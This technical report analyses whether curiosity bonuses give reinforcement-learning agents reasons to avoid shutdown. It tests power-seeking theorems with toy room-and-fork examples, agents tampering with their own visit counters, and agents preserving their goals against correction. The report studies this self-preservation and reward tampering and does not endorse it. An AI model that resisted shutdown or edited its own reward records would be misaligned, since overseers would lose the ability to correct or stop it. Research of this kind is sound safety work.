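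The two planning readings have counterparts in work on human preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an AI assistant whose user's preferences change, partly because of what the assistant does. The model adds a reward parameter θ to the usual MDP, and one transition function governs both θ and the state. If θ stands for the agent's memory instead of the user's state of mind, the model describes a curious agent, although Carroll and colleagues do not use it that way. They compare eight objectives. An agent that optimises "real-time reward" evaluates each moment with the θ of that moment, as a foreseeing planner does. An agent that optimises "initial reward" evaluates everything with the first θ, so it is a frozen-bonus planner that never replans.

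A reward for novelty may be a fixed reward rather than a changing one. Someone who has just eaten breakfast and turns down a second one has not obviously changed their preferences, and Carroll and colleagues think that satiation should generally not count as a change of reward function. Similarly, a curious agent that leaves a familiar room wanted new things all along. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) has a formalism that suits this view. Like Ring and Orseau's, its utility functions take the whole history as input, and its version of the knowledge-seeking agent has a fixed utility function, equal to 1 minus the probability the agent assigned to its history.

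This seems a sensible way to describe curiosity, but it doesn't make the theorems apply, because the function no longer gives each state a single number. It also commits us to the foreseeing reading. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that treating θ as part of the state is most naturally interpreted as choosing the real-time objective.

To find out which reading fits an agent, it helps to look at what its planner takes as input. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives pseudo-code for several designs. One planner predicts only future states and scores them with the current reward function. A robot that searches imagined trajectories for the places its current novelty network rates highest is a frozen-bonus planner of this kind. Another planner predicts the rewards it will receive, which makes it a foreseeing planner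 if its predictions include the decline of the bonus. A policy with its own memory comes close to foreseeing the decline if it trains over many episodes and the visit counts reset to zero in each, because the returns it learns from already include the decline.

Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms that learn action values from experience, fit neither planning reading well because their estimates mix bonuses from different times, including the used-up bonuses that Morere and Ramos complain about. Everitt and colleagues (2016) treat each algorithm as one unchanging policy that maps histories to actions, even though the action it takes in a given state changes as it learns. This is close to the training-process reading, which Turner and Tadepalli adopt when they discuss reinforcement learning. They attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the resulting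 policy. Only the training-process reading makes sense for a policy whose developers switched the bonus off after training, since it has no bonus left to plan for.

If an agent looks only one step ahead, frozen and foreseeing planning are the same, because the memory can't change before the next reward. The difference between them matters more as γ approaches 1.

### Same behaviour, different plans

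Suppose a robot has three connected rooms to explore, a square-root count bonus and γ = 0.9. A frozen-bonus planner picks a room and plans to stay there forever. It predicts a return of 10 because it assumes every visit will give a bonus of 1, but staying would give it about 4.5. A foreseeing planner plans to rotate through the rooms, which gives it about 6.5.

Yet someone watching the two robots might see no difference. After one step in the first room, the frozen-bonus planner replans with an updated count, rates the other two rooms higher, and moves on. It keeps rotating through the rooms, although at every step it plans to stay in one room.

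The difference shows up when a choice is irreversible. Suppose the robot has visited each of the three rooms once and now stands at a junction. It can go back to them or enter a storeroom it has never seen, and either choice is permanent.

| Planner | Value it gives the storeroom | Value it gives the three rooms | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen bonus | 10 | 7.1 | Storeroom |
| Foreseeing | 4.5 | 5.2 | Three rooms |

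These figures are my own calculations from the definitions. The frozen-bonus planner gives up three places for one because it doesn't account for the bonus shrinking with repeated visits. A junction like this could be used to test which planner an agent has. Because the choice at the junction is irreversible, as shutdown is, it also shows why it matters for the theorems which reward we take the agent to optimise.

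### Stopping or erasing the record

The readings also differ over whether the agent would gain by interfering with its own memory. Everitt and colleagues study the corresponding question for task rewards in a small grid world, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also use two special tiles to switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

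An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. Everitt and colleagues contrast it with two agents that score the future by their current reward function. The TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) takes into account that its later self will act on whatever reward function it has by then, so it avoids the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions. It doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

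They leave intrinsic objectives for future work, so the example below extends their analysis and isn't one of their results. Suppose the robot in the three rooms finds two buttons. One stops its visit counter for good and the other resets it to zero. Pressing either button takes one step and earns no reward.

A foreseeing planner has a reason to press either. If it stops the counter before its first visit, every visit gives a reward of 1. That is worth 9 after the lost step, compared with 6.5 for exploring normally. If it has already visited each room four times, carrying on is worth about 3.8, while resetting the counter and starting again is worth about 5.9. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that maximises real-time reward. Their setting has two reward functions and a deterministic, one-way change from one to the other. If the best average reward after the change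 exceeds the best average without it, the change is optimal for a long enough planning horizon. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the robot, whose counter has more than two settings, but the robot's long-run average reward is 1 with the counter stopped and 0 with it running, which is the largest gap possible.

A frozen-bonus planner that ignores how its preferences will later change gains nothing by pressing the buttons. It scores every future visit using the current counts, even if the counter later changes, so pressing a button only wastes a step.

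A frozen-bonus planner that anticipates that its preferences will change would stop the counter but not reset it. Suppose it has visited rooms a and b three times each and room c never. By today's record, a visit to c is worth 1 and a visit to a or b is worth 0.5, so the planner wants its later self to stay in c. If the counter keeps running, its later self will soon start to rotate among the rooms, which is worth only 0.67 per step by today's record. Stopping the counter prevents this. Resetting it would make the rooms look equally new, and the rotation would begin at once.

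This agent protects its present goal, as several results show a rational agent should. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent which judges changes to itself by its present utility function will not choose to modify that function. The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues strengthens this result by showing that all of the agent's optimal policies, not just one, essentially leave the function alone. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent anticipates the consequences and evaluates them by its current utility function. This is awkward for a curious agent whose current goal includes the current state of its memory, because protecting that goal means not letting anything become familiar.

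Prediction-error bonuses complicate this further because they depend on the agent's own model of the world. Everitt and colleagues consider agents whose reward depends on their beliefs, and find that the TI-considering version may have a reason to preserve its predictive model, even against further training. By analogy, an agent that receives prediction error as its bonus might gain by ceasing to learn, but it also has a strong reason to keep learning, because it needs the model for planning. Everitt and colleagues also claim that the only goal such an agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it, but they assume that the function carries no information about how the world works. That assumption could hold for a visit counter, but it fails badly for a bonus computed from the agent's model of the world.

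The knowledge-seeking agent of the 2016 paper avoids this. Its utility depends on what happened rather than on what a counter shows, so losing the record would only make it forget where it had been.

| Agent | What scores a future visit | Stopping the counter | Resetting the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen bonus, ignores later changes of mind | Today's record | No gain | No gain |
| Frozen bonus, anticipates them | Today's record | Gain | Loss |
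| Foreseeing, paid from the stored record | The record at the time of the visit | Gain | Gain |
| Foreseeing, values the true history | Everything that has happened by then | Loss | Loss |

Most bonuses in practice come from a stored record, so the main concern here is a capable planner that foresees how its bonus will change. The table has no row for training processes because they don't plan, although the policies they produce might.

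### What the theorems say about a frozen bonus

When φ is fixed, the square-root count bonus assigns each place the number 1/√(n+1), where n is the number of visits so far. The frozen bonus is therefore an ordinary reward vector, and the theorems apply to it. (A bonus such as prediction error also depends on how the agent reached a place, so it would first have to be rewritten as a reward for states.) Suppose the bonuses for the next visit to shutdown and to the three rooms at the fork are 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50, in some order. The agent avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 possible orders, as it would with any four distinct values.

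Turner and colleagues remark that their results "also apply to degenerate distributions", meaning cases where we know exactly which reward function the agent will optimise. They do, but a count of permutations doesn't tell us whether the known vector favours staying on. To find out, we would have to work out the optimal plan, and then we would no longer need the theorem. It is also hard to justify treating a bonus's permutations as equally likely on the grounds that we don't know the bonus, since the agent's history determines which vector it has.

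Replanning causes a further problem, because an agent that tends to avoid shutdown at each decision may still be likely to shut down eventually. A frozen-bonus planner decides afresh whenever it stands at the fork, and it stops for good the first time it chooses shutdown. Suppose the agent could return to the fork and found the bonuses in a new random order each time. It would avoid shutdown with a probability of 75% at each visit, but the chance that it was still running after ten visits would be about 6%.

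### Permuting the visit record

Turner and Tadepalli allow the parameter to be something other than a reward, so one could try permuting the visit record. They do not consider visit records, and the following derivation is original.

We add doors that let the agent return to the fork from any room, because otherwise an agent that had explored the rooms could never reach the shutdown state. The agent is a frozen-bonus planner that gets a first-visit bonus for the shutdown state and each of the three rooms, but no reward for the fork. Its record lists which of these four places it has visited. If exactly one place remains unvisited, there are four possible records.

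1. The frozen bonus is 1 for the unvisited place and 0 for the others. At the fork, the agent therefore goes to the unvisited place.
2. If that place is a room, the agent keeps running. If it is the shutdown state, the agent shuts down.
3. Take the record in which only shutdown is unvisited. Swapping its entry for shutdown with its entry for a, b or c gives the other three records, and the agent keeps running under each of them.
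4. These three records differ from one another, and each has exactly one unvisited place. Theorem 3.6 therefore applies with n = 3, and three of the four records keep the agent running.

Each step is correct, but we can't use the conclusion to predict what the agent will do. If shutdown is final, an agent that is still running has never visited the shutdown state. The three records that lead the agent to keep running all mark shutdown as visited, so no running agent can have any of them. Once the agent has explored the rooms, its record must be the one in which only shutdown is new, so it walks back to the fork and shuts down.

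Suppose such an agent has γ = 0.9 and breaks ties at random. All four places are new at first, so it shuts down immediately with probability 1/4. Otherwise it enters a room. From there, the unvisited rooms are one step away and shutdown is two, so discounting makes it visit the other rooms first. It has seen all three rooms after step 3, returns to the fork on step 4 and shuts down on step 5. The agent therefore always shuts down by step 5, even though the permutation argument gave three-to-one odds that it would avoid shutdown.

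The argument fails one of the conditions for retargetability, that every permuted parameter must still be in the set under consideration. When permutations can lead outside the set, Turner and Tadepalli count only the part of the orbit inside it. If the set contains only the records a running agent could have, that part has a single member, which favours shutdown. The count is therefore 0 for staying on and 1 for shutdown, instead of 3 and 1.

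### How far the example generalises

The difficulty with permuting records is fairly general, because the layout of the environment determines which records are possible. If the agent can reach room b only through room a, it cannot have visited b without visiting a, so swapping the entries for a and b may produce an impossible record. Anyone who wants to use a visit record as the parameter has to show that the permuted records could occur.

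Whether the agent shuts down depends much more on the details, especially on whether the shutdown state gives its reward once or repeatedly. With the square-root count bonus, shutdown has the highest bonus as soon as the agent has visited every room once. If the shutdown state keeps giving its reward, as in Turner and colleagues' model, a frozen-bonus planner that is at the fork at that point will shut down. If it gives the reward only once, as in Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent takes longer to leave for the shutdown state. It does so after visiting every room 123 times at γ = 0.9, and about 10,200 times at γ = 0.99.

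A designer could also decide that shutdown never gives a bonus. A frozen-bonus planner with a square-root count bonus would then stay on indefinitely, because every room always gives some bonus. With a first-visit bonus, it would become indifferent between staying on and shutting down once it had explored the rooms. The behaviour doesn't depend on the number of rooms in either case, since a single room would have the same effect.

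In training, an agent usually restarts after each episode, and its record may survive the restart. The record can then include visits to the shutdown state, but it is unlikely to be balanced, because the agent can enter that state only once per episode. Suppose each of ten episodes includes five visits to every room and ends in shutdown. The bonus would then be 0.30 for the next visit to shutdown and only 0.14 for the next visit to a room.

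For bonuses that generalise from one observation to another, such as random network distillation, the value of the shutdown state depends on what it looks like to the agent. A blank screen might seem new, or it might resemble a blank wall that the agent has seen many times. An agent rewarded for learning progress has no measure of its progress in a place it has never been, so the designer must choose a starting value. In these cases we can't use the argument about records to predict what the agent will do at the fork.

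A defender of the theorems could reply that we should permute something the designer controls. Suppose each of the four places has a weight, and the bonus is that weight divided by √N. The designer assigns the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 in any order. All 24 orders are now possible, so the objection about impossible records doesn't apply. The table shows how many of them keep a frozen-bonus planner running when it stands at the fork, if the shutdown state keeps paying and the agent has never been there. (These counts are original calculations too.)

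| Visits to each room so far | Orders that keep the agent running |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 of 24 |
| 1 | 12 of 24 |
| 4 | 6 of 24 |
| 16 | 0 of 24 |

Before the agent has explored anything, the count is the same as for a fixed reward. The count falls as the agent becomes familiar with the rooms, because experience lowers the rooms' rewards but not the shutdown state's. After sixteen visits to each room, the agent would shut down even if the designer had given shutdown the lowest weight.

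## Putting the agent's memory into the state

A frozen bonus is a fixed reward, but it is incorrect after one step. The usual way to get a fixed reward that stays correct is to define the state as the agent's position together with its visit record. "In room a for the first time" and "in room a for the fifth time" are then different states, each with a reward that never changes. The theorems require a reward vector with one entry per state, which these augmented states make possible.

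### Why a hidden memory causes trouble

Creus Castanyer and colleagues propose this change because agents find it hard to optimise bonuses that vary over time. An ordinary agent chooses its actions from what it observes, which doesn't include φ. Its reward depends on something hidden, so the problem becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP). An MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but a POMDP may have none that depends only on the current observation. They give the example of a world whose rewards differ between odd and even time steps. An agent that can't tell odd from even has to act the same way on both, although the best policy alternates.

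A first-visit bonus has the same effect on a robot that starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor. To collect the bonus at both ends, the robot should walk to one end, come back, and walk to the other. But it sees the same thing both times it stands in the middle cell, so a fixed rule based on position sends it to the same end twice, and it never collects the second bonus. If the robot can also see its visit record, a fixed rule can send it to the other end the second time.

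The method of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, called SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration), gives the agent φ as an extra input. In the augmented MDP, each action moves both parts of the state:

$$(s_t, \phi_t) \to (s_{t+1}, \phi_{t+1}), \qquad r_t = B(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1} \mid \phi_t)$$

The formula B stays the same, and only the state that goes into it changes. A policy optimal here is also optimal for the original problem, because the rewards and transitions are the same. It is also a foreseeing policy, since it takes into account how its own actions will change φ.

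The method requires only that the agent can compute φ_{t+1} from φ_t and the latest transition. Visit counts meet this condition, since each visit adds one to a single entry. The entropy-seeking agent in the paper stores the mean and spread of the states it has seen. Strictly, the state should also include the number of observations, because a new observation shifts the mean of ten numbers more than the mean of a thousand. For prediction error, φ would have to include all the weights of the predicting network and anything else that determines its next update, such as stored training data. Creus Castanyer and colleagues blame changing weights for the instability of such bonuses, but they work out a usable φ only for counts, state entropy and a pseudo-count method called E3B.

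The SOFE experiments compared agents that received the same count-based bonuses but differed in whether they could see the counts. In 32-by-32 mazes, the agents that saw the counts generally covered more ground. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 correct actions, agents without any bonus never reached it, and several learning algorithms came close to the best possible score only when they could see the counts. This was true even of an agent with a recurrent network, which could in principle have learned to keep count itself. Results were more mixed on DeepSea, a grid task where a score of 1 is roughly perfect. On the largest grid, the best SOFE agent scored 0.42, against 0.10 for the best agent from a rival method that trains separate policies for exploring and for the task. On the second-smallest grid, the rival method scored higher, 0.95 to 0.78.

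They also edited the record by hand, giving trained agents counts that marked every cell except one as visited. The agents headed straight for that cell, so they act on position and memory together, as the augmented MDP assumes. None of the environments gave them a way to shut down, so the experiments don't test for power-seeking. They do give a reason to check whether an agent can see φ. The theorems of Turner and colleagues compare policies that map each state to an action. An agent with no access to φ can't carry out most of the policies in the augmented MDP, so a result about which of them is optimal doesn't describe it.

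### When the memory is a belief

When the intrinsic reward is information gain, the agent's memory is a belief about the environment. The augmented model is then a Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses this model to analyse intrinsic rewards in general. The agent starts with a prior over the MDPs it might be in. Each state combines the agent's position with its full history of observations and rewards, which determines its current belief.

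In their example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed where eating gives a reward of 21. Walking to a nearby bush reduces its reward by 5, and there is a 10% chance that the bush has better food. Being on the weed before checking the bush is a different state from being there afterward. An impatient caterpillar just eats the weed, but a patient one checks the bush because it knows that it will stay if it finds better food and otherwise return to the weed for good. Lidayan and colleagues describe the patient caterpillar's policy as planning through its own learning.

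Here the caterpillar wants information only as a means to food. Lidayan and colleagues split the value of an augmented state into two parts to make this explicit. With h for the current history and h₀ for the initial one,

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}$$

A television that shows random channels gives the agent a lot of data but no value of information, because none of it helps the agent get more reward. Any bonus that depends on the history, including prediction error, is a valid reward function for the BAMDP.

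One class of bonuses makes the whole difficulty disappear. Let U(h) be any bounded number that measures how desirable a history is, such as how many different rooms it includes. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the bonus

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\, U(h_t) - U(h_{t-1})$$

never changes which policies are optimal, because the terms cancel when one adds them up, and every policy ends up with the same total, −U(h₀). They also prove the converse, that a bonus of any other form changes the optimal policy in some environment.

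At the fork, with U as the number of rooms seen and γ = 0.9, a robot that looks into all three rooms and then stays put gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and afterwards −0.3 at every step. The discounted gains come to 2.187, and so do the discounted losses. A robot that shuts down immediately also gets 0. The bonus therefore gives neither robot a reason to prefer staying on, and the theorems for fixed rewards apply to whatever task reward remains. (Lidayan and colleagues don't discuss shutdown; the numbers follow from their formula.)

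The cancellation depends on the losses continuing after shutdown. If they stop, a robot that has seen three rooms and can reach an off switch has a future return of −3 if it stays on, and can avoid nearly all of that loss by switching itself off. This is a known problem with ending an episode early, because a term that depends on U at the last step then remains in the sum.

Most bonuses in use don't have this cancelling form. Information gain has it when γ = 1, with U as the agent's certainty. Prediction error and state entropy don't, although Lidayan and colleagues explain how a designer might convert prediction error. In their Mountain Car experiment, a simulated car loses 1 per step until it reaches a flag on a hill, which ends the episode. When they added a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley, the car learned to avoid the flag so that it could keep collecting the bonus. This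 resembles shutdown avoidance, but the bonus was a fixed function of position, so the result isn't evidence about rewards that change as the agent learns. With a bonus of the cancelling form, based on the farthest point the car had reached so far, it learned to reach the flag sooner than it did with no bonus.

### Twelve places to stay

Augmenting the state is an accepted technique in the theory. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a post about an earlier version of the results, uses it to convert environments where the next state depends on several previous ones into equivalent MDPs. So we can apply the theorems to the augmented fork. The counts below are derived from the definitions and don't come from any of the papers.

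In the version of the fork with no way back, the memory can be the set of rooms the robot has seen. In room a, that set includes a and may or may not include b and c, which gives four possibilities. Rooms b and c also have four each, so there are 12 combinations of room and memory. The robot can remain in any of them forever, because staying in a room adds nothing to the set. There is still only one shutdown state, because the robot can enter it only from the fork, before it has seen any rooms.

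Theorem 6.13 applies to these 13 states. An average-optimal agent avoids shutdown in 12 of every 13 permutations (92%), up from 75%. For an agent with γ close to 0, the share is still 75%, because only three of the 12 non-shutdown states are one step from the fork.

The extra nine states come from the robot's memory, so this apparently stronger result again depends on how finely the model divides up the world. If the memory counts visits up to K, there are 3(K + 1)² augmented states in which the robot can stay forever. With K = 10 that makes 363, and the share that avoids shutdown rises to 99.7%.

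The 12 states also have little to do with curiosity. The agent has seen all the rooms in only three of them. In the other nine, it never opens at least one door, because the highest reward happens to be, for example, for standing in room a without having seen room c. An agent with a first-visit bonus would never leave a door unopened.

POWER shows the same thing. Suppose each augmented state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, and γ is close to 1.

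| What the robot has done | States where it could still stay | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet, at the fork | 13 | 0.93 |
| Seen one room | 8 | 0.89 |
| Seen two rooms | 5 | 0.83 |
| Seen all three rooms | 3 | 0.75 |
| Shut down | 1 | 0.50 |

Exploring lowers a curious robot's POWER, because each new room it sees removes the option of never having seen it. This is formally correct, but few people would call it a loss of power. It happens because the reward can depend on the memory in arbitrary ways.

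The actual bonus is very unusual among its permutations. To write the first-visit bonus as a reward vector, the state must also include whether the robot is in the room for the first time. That doubles the 12 states to 24, and the fork and the shutdown state bring the total to 26. If shutdown earns no bonus, the vector has a 1 for each of the 12 "first time here" states and a 0 for the other 14, which gives it 9,657,700 distinct permutations. Under average reward, shutting down is strictly better than entering in 78 of them and strictly worse in about 5.2 million, and the rest are ties, so the theorem's claim about the orbit holds. But the robot can be in each "first time here" state only once, so the actual bonus is one of just 13 vectors that give zero average reward whatever the robot does.

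Restricting the permutations to those that turn a novelty bonus into a novelty bonus doesn't help. Such a permutation might swap the names of rooms a and b everywhere, in the memory as well as the position, but the swap gives back the same bonus. The orbit then has only one member, so we learn nothing by counting its members.

### Why average reward produces a tie

The square-root count bonus needs actual counts, which grow without limit. This violates the theorems' requirement of a finite world, which *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* lists among the assumptions it does not relax. Every step in a room takes the robot to an augmented state that it visits only once. In the long run, the robot spends a zero share of its time in each such state, so there is nothing for Theorem 6.13 to compare.

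Capping the counts makes the model finite but changes the reward. With a cap of 100, the robot's bonus falls to 0.1 per step and stays there. If shutdown earns nothing, an average-optimal robot then strictly prefers to stay on, only because the designer capped the counts.

One can also calculate the average directly, without the augmented states. The table compares a robot that stays in one room with a robot that rotates through three, both with the uncapped square-root bonus.

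| Steps | Total, one room | Average | Total, three rooms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6 | 0.186 | 30.5 | 0.305 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 0.020 | 342 | 0.034 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999 | 0.002 | 3,460 | 0.003 |

For k rooms and T steps the total is roughly 2√(kT), and no policy that uses only k states can exceed that. The average is therefore at most 2√(k/T), which goes to zero for every policy as T grows. The robot that rotates has earned 143 more than the other robot after ten thousand steps and over 1,400 more after a million, but both have a long-run average reward of zero, as does a robot that shut down at the start.

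A world that never runs out of new places avoids the tie. If every step can lead to a new room, a first-visit bonus gives the robot 1 per step while it keeps walking, compared with an average of 0 in shutdown. But such a world has infinitely many states, which again takes it outside the theorem. This seems like a technicality, since no machine will exhaust the internet in its lifetime. But for the same reason, average reward is a poor fit for such a machine, because it measures a long run in which novelty has run out, and the machine never gets that far.

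### Rewards for whole histories

Turner has examined a more general case, in which utility is assigned to whole histories and need not be a sum of rewards for states. This case doesn't require an MDP. The agent only needs to choose among finitely many outcomes, each a history or a lottery over histories, and maximise expected utility.

In his example, an agent sees an image of 100 by 100 black or white pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If its first action is to flip the first pixel, it "dies", and nothing it does later affects what it sees. The strength of the tendency to avoid dying depends on what the utility function can distinguish:

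- If utility depends on the sequence of images, there is one possible history after dying and 10,000⁴⁹, or 10¹⁹⁶, after flipping the second pixel. For every utility function, at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 permuted versions make survival at least as good as death.
- If utility depends on the actions as well, there is no tendency. A dead agent still chooses pixels, and each sequence of useless choices counts as a separate history. Both branches then contain equally many histories, so swapping the branches turns every utility function that favours death into one that favours survival, and the reverse.
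- If the agent maximises average reward over states, the tendency is moderate. With images of 2 by 2 pixels, it can end in one of 16 living states or in a single dead one, so 16 of every 17 permutations favour survival. For utilities over image sequences in the same small world, the ratio is about 3 × 10²⁹ to 1.

The first of these effects has a practical counterpart in chess. Beal and Smith found that a program that scores positions with random numbers plays better the deeper it searches. A line of play that leaves more moves open leads to more positions, so it is more likely to include one with a very high score. Having more moves is usually good in chess, so favoring these lines improves the program's play.

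A novelty bonus depends on the states the agent has visited, so it belongs with utilities over observations. It would move towards the second class if it also rewarded new actions, but only if the agent's choices were still recorded after shutdown, as the argument for "no tendency" requires. A curious agent's memory is normally part of the agent and stops recording when the agent shuts down, so all its futures after shutdown are the same.

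The odds of 10¹⁹⁶ to 1 come from counting permuted utilities, most of which nobody would write down, so they are not the odds that a curious agent avoids shutdown. One such function assigns high utility to a particular sequence of 50 images and low utility to the same sequence with one pixel changed. A first-visit bonus, by contrast, treats all histories with the same number of new states alike, apart from timing. Giving simpler functions more weight does not justify the odds either. Describing a permuted function may require describing the permutation, which can take as much information as describing the environment, so the many permuted versions may together weigh less than the simple original. Turner now considers the result correct but irrelevant to alignment in practice, because reward functions are not the goals of trained systems and real policies are not optimal.

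### What the form of a bonus restores

If counting over arbitrary functions proves too little, another approach is to reason from the form of each bonus. The table gives each bonus's long-run average in a finite world for an agent that stays on, assuming that learning eventually settles and that the shutdown state is perfectly predictable.

| Bonus | Memory to add to the state | Long-run average while running | Compared with shutdown |
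|---|---|---|---|
| First-visit | Which states the agent has seen | 0 | Tie |
| Square-root count | Visit counts | 0 | Tie |
| Information gain | Belief about the environment | 0, since the expected total cannot exceed the initial uncertainty | Tie |
| Learning progress | The predictive model | 0 | Tie |
| State entropy | Share of time spent in each state | log k, if the agent divides its time equally among k states | Running is better |
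| Prediction error | The predictive model | The error that noise makes unavoidable | Running is better if some room is noisy |

State entropy is the clearest case in which a changing bonus makes an agent avoid shutdown. Rotating through three rooms gives the agent log 3, or about 1.10, per step, while staying in any single state, including shutdown, gives an average of 0, the worst it can do. Theorem 6.13 can't produce this result because alternating between rooms is a dominated option when the reward is fixed.

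An entropy bonus can also distract an agent from its task for the same reason. Lidayan and colleagues gave an agent 100 levers, only one of which gave task reward, and a bonus for the entropy of its last ten pulls. The agent kept switching between that lever and the others, so it got less task reward than it would have by pulling that lever every time.

The tie for the square-root bonus disappears if we compare running totals over a long but finite period instead of averages. Suppose again that the designer gives each place a weight w and the bonus is w/√N. A foreseeing, undiscounted agent can do best by visiting each room in proportion to the square of its weight, which earns a total of about

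$$2\sqrt{T\,(w_a^2 + w_b^2 + w_c^2)}$$

over T steps. A shutdown state that keeps paying earns about 2w₀√T, where w₀ is its weight. The agent therefore stays on if the squares of the three room weights add up to more than the square of the shutdown weight.

This always holds if any room has a higher weight than shutdown, so the agent stays on in at least 18 of the 24 orders, for any four distinct weights. With the weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 it is exactly 18, because 1 + 4 + 9 is less than 16. With 5, 6, 7 and 8 it is all 24. (This is a new derivation for one kind of bonus at one fork, not a published theorem.)

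The result holds for large T no matter how familiar the rooms are, whereas the frozen-bonus planner with weights of 1 to 4 shut down in all 24 orders after sixteen visits to each room. How large T must be varies. If all the weights are 1 and the agent has visited each room sixteen times, shutdown scores higher at first, and the rooms overtake it after about 115 steps. An agent that discounts heavily would give little weight to rewards that far ahead.

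## Working out what a particular bonus rewards

The calculation with weighted square-root bonuses needed no claim about what "most" rewards favour, because it started from a known formula. Designers of curious agents usually know the formula for their bonus, so they can work out directly whether it gives the agent a reason to stay on. This takes three steps:

1. Write down the bonus, the memory φ it depends on, and the rule that updates φ.
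2. Decide what happens at shutdown: whether entering the shutdown state earns a bonus, whether payments continue afterwards, and whether φ keeps changing.
3. Compare the best returns the agent can get by shutting down now, by shutting down later, and by never shutting down.

The answers describe a foreseeing planner, which takes into account how its bonus will change. The returns for the fork and the other small examples are this report's own calculations from the definitions.

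### First-visit and square-root bonuses at the fork

Suppose the robot is at the fork, receives a first-visit bonus with γ = 0.9, and cannot return to the fork once it has entered a room. Entering the shutdown state counts as a first visit, so shutting down at once returns 1. Touring the three rooms returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the robot takes the tour. Afterwards every plan returns 0, and the robot keeps running only because it cannot get back to the switch.

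With added doors leading back to the fork, which itself earns nothing, the robot can tour the rooms in three steps, return to the fork on the fourth and shut down on the fifth, for a total of 2.71 + 0.9⁴ = 3.37. No other plan earns more, so the robot delays shutdown but still chooses it after the tour. If entering the shutdown state earns nothing, the most the robot can earn is 2.71 again, and after the tour it is indifferent between staying on and shutting down.

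An operator who wants the robot to shut down immediately could offer it a larger bonus for doing so. The bonus has to exceed 2.71 if there are no doors back to the fork, and 7.88 if there are, because the robot can then tour the rooms first and still collect about two thirds of the bonus's value. If every step in a room also earns a small fixed task reward, the robot stays on after its tour only when that reward is above 0.09 per step.

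With the square-root count bonus, and if shutdown is permanent, the robot gets its highest return, 6.53, by rotating through the rooms. If it shuts down and the shutdown state keeps giving a bonus of 1/√N as the count N rises, its return is 4.47, the same as for staying in one room. Other assumptions about shutdown give very different figures.

| What happens in the shutdown state | Return from shutting down, first-visit bonus | Return from shutting down, square-root bonus |
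|---|---|---|
| It pays nothing | 0 | 0 |
| It pays once, on entry | 1 | 1 |
| It keeps paying, and the visit count keeps rising | 1 | 4.47 |
| It keeps paying, but the visit count stops at 1 | 10 | 10 |
| *Best return from the rooms, for comparison* | *2.71* | *6.53* |

The answer for both bonuses reverses if the count stops at 1. This case combines two assumptions that are each natural on their own. Turner and colleagues let terminal states keep giving reward, and a robot's visit counter would normally stop when the robot shuts down. Under both assumptions, shutdown counts as new forever, so the agent keeps receiving the bonus there.

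With doors back to the fork, the square-root robot behaves much like the first-visit one, provided the shutdown state keeps giving the bonus and counting visits. It visits each room six times, returns to the fork and shuts down, for a return of 6.64, compared with 6.53 if it never shut down. A more patient robot makes more visits before shutting down, about 38 per room at γ = 0.99. The frozen-bonus planner was ready to shut down after one visit to each room, so anticipating changes in the bonus delays shutdown here but doesn't prevent it.

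### The sign of the reward

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study agents whose environment may stop sending them inputs. They let the probabilities of an agent's possible next inputs add up to less than 1, and interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a permanent state where the reward is always 0.

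The sign of the other rewards then determines what the agent does. If they are never negative, an agent that knows its environment will not take an action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided some action has a value above 0. If they are all negative, the agent will take such a fatal action when one is available.

This result covers some moving rewards that the power-seeking theorems do not. Martin and colleagues don't discuss intrinsic rewards, but they allow a reward to depend on the agent's whole history, so a bonus that falls with each visit fits their definitions if we treat it as coming from the environment. Count bonuses, squared prediction errors and information gain are never negative. The result rules out only certain and immediate death. It doesn't rule out an action that kills the agent 99% of the time, and it has no implications for whether the agent keeps its options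 open. It also doesn't apply to a first-visit robot that has seen everything, because every action then has value 0. Martin and colleagues set such cases aside as uninteresting, but a first-visit robot in a finite world eventually reaches one.

Real agents often receive both positive and negative rewards. Suppose the robot with a first-visit bonus also loses 0.3 for every step it runs, perhaps as a penalty for using energy, and that shutting down gives no reward and ends the penalty. Without doors back to the fork, touring the rooms is worth 2.71 − 3 = −0.29, so the robot shuts down at once. With the doors, it can tour the rooms and then shut down, which is worth 1.68.

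A developer can cause the same change by accident. Suppose one robot gets a bonus of 1 for a new room and 0 for a familiar one, while another gets 0 for a new room and −1 for a familiar one. If both run forever, they rank the available tours in the same order. But if shutting down gives a reward of 0, the second robot shuts down immediately, whether or not any doors lead back to earlier rooms. Subtracting an average from a bonus to centre it on zero has a similar effect, unless the developer also subtracts that average from the reward for the shutdown state.

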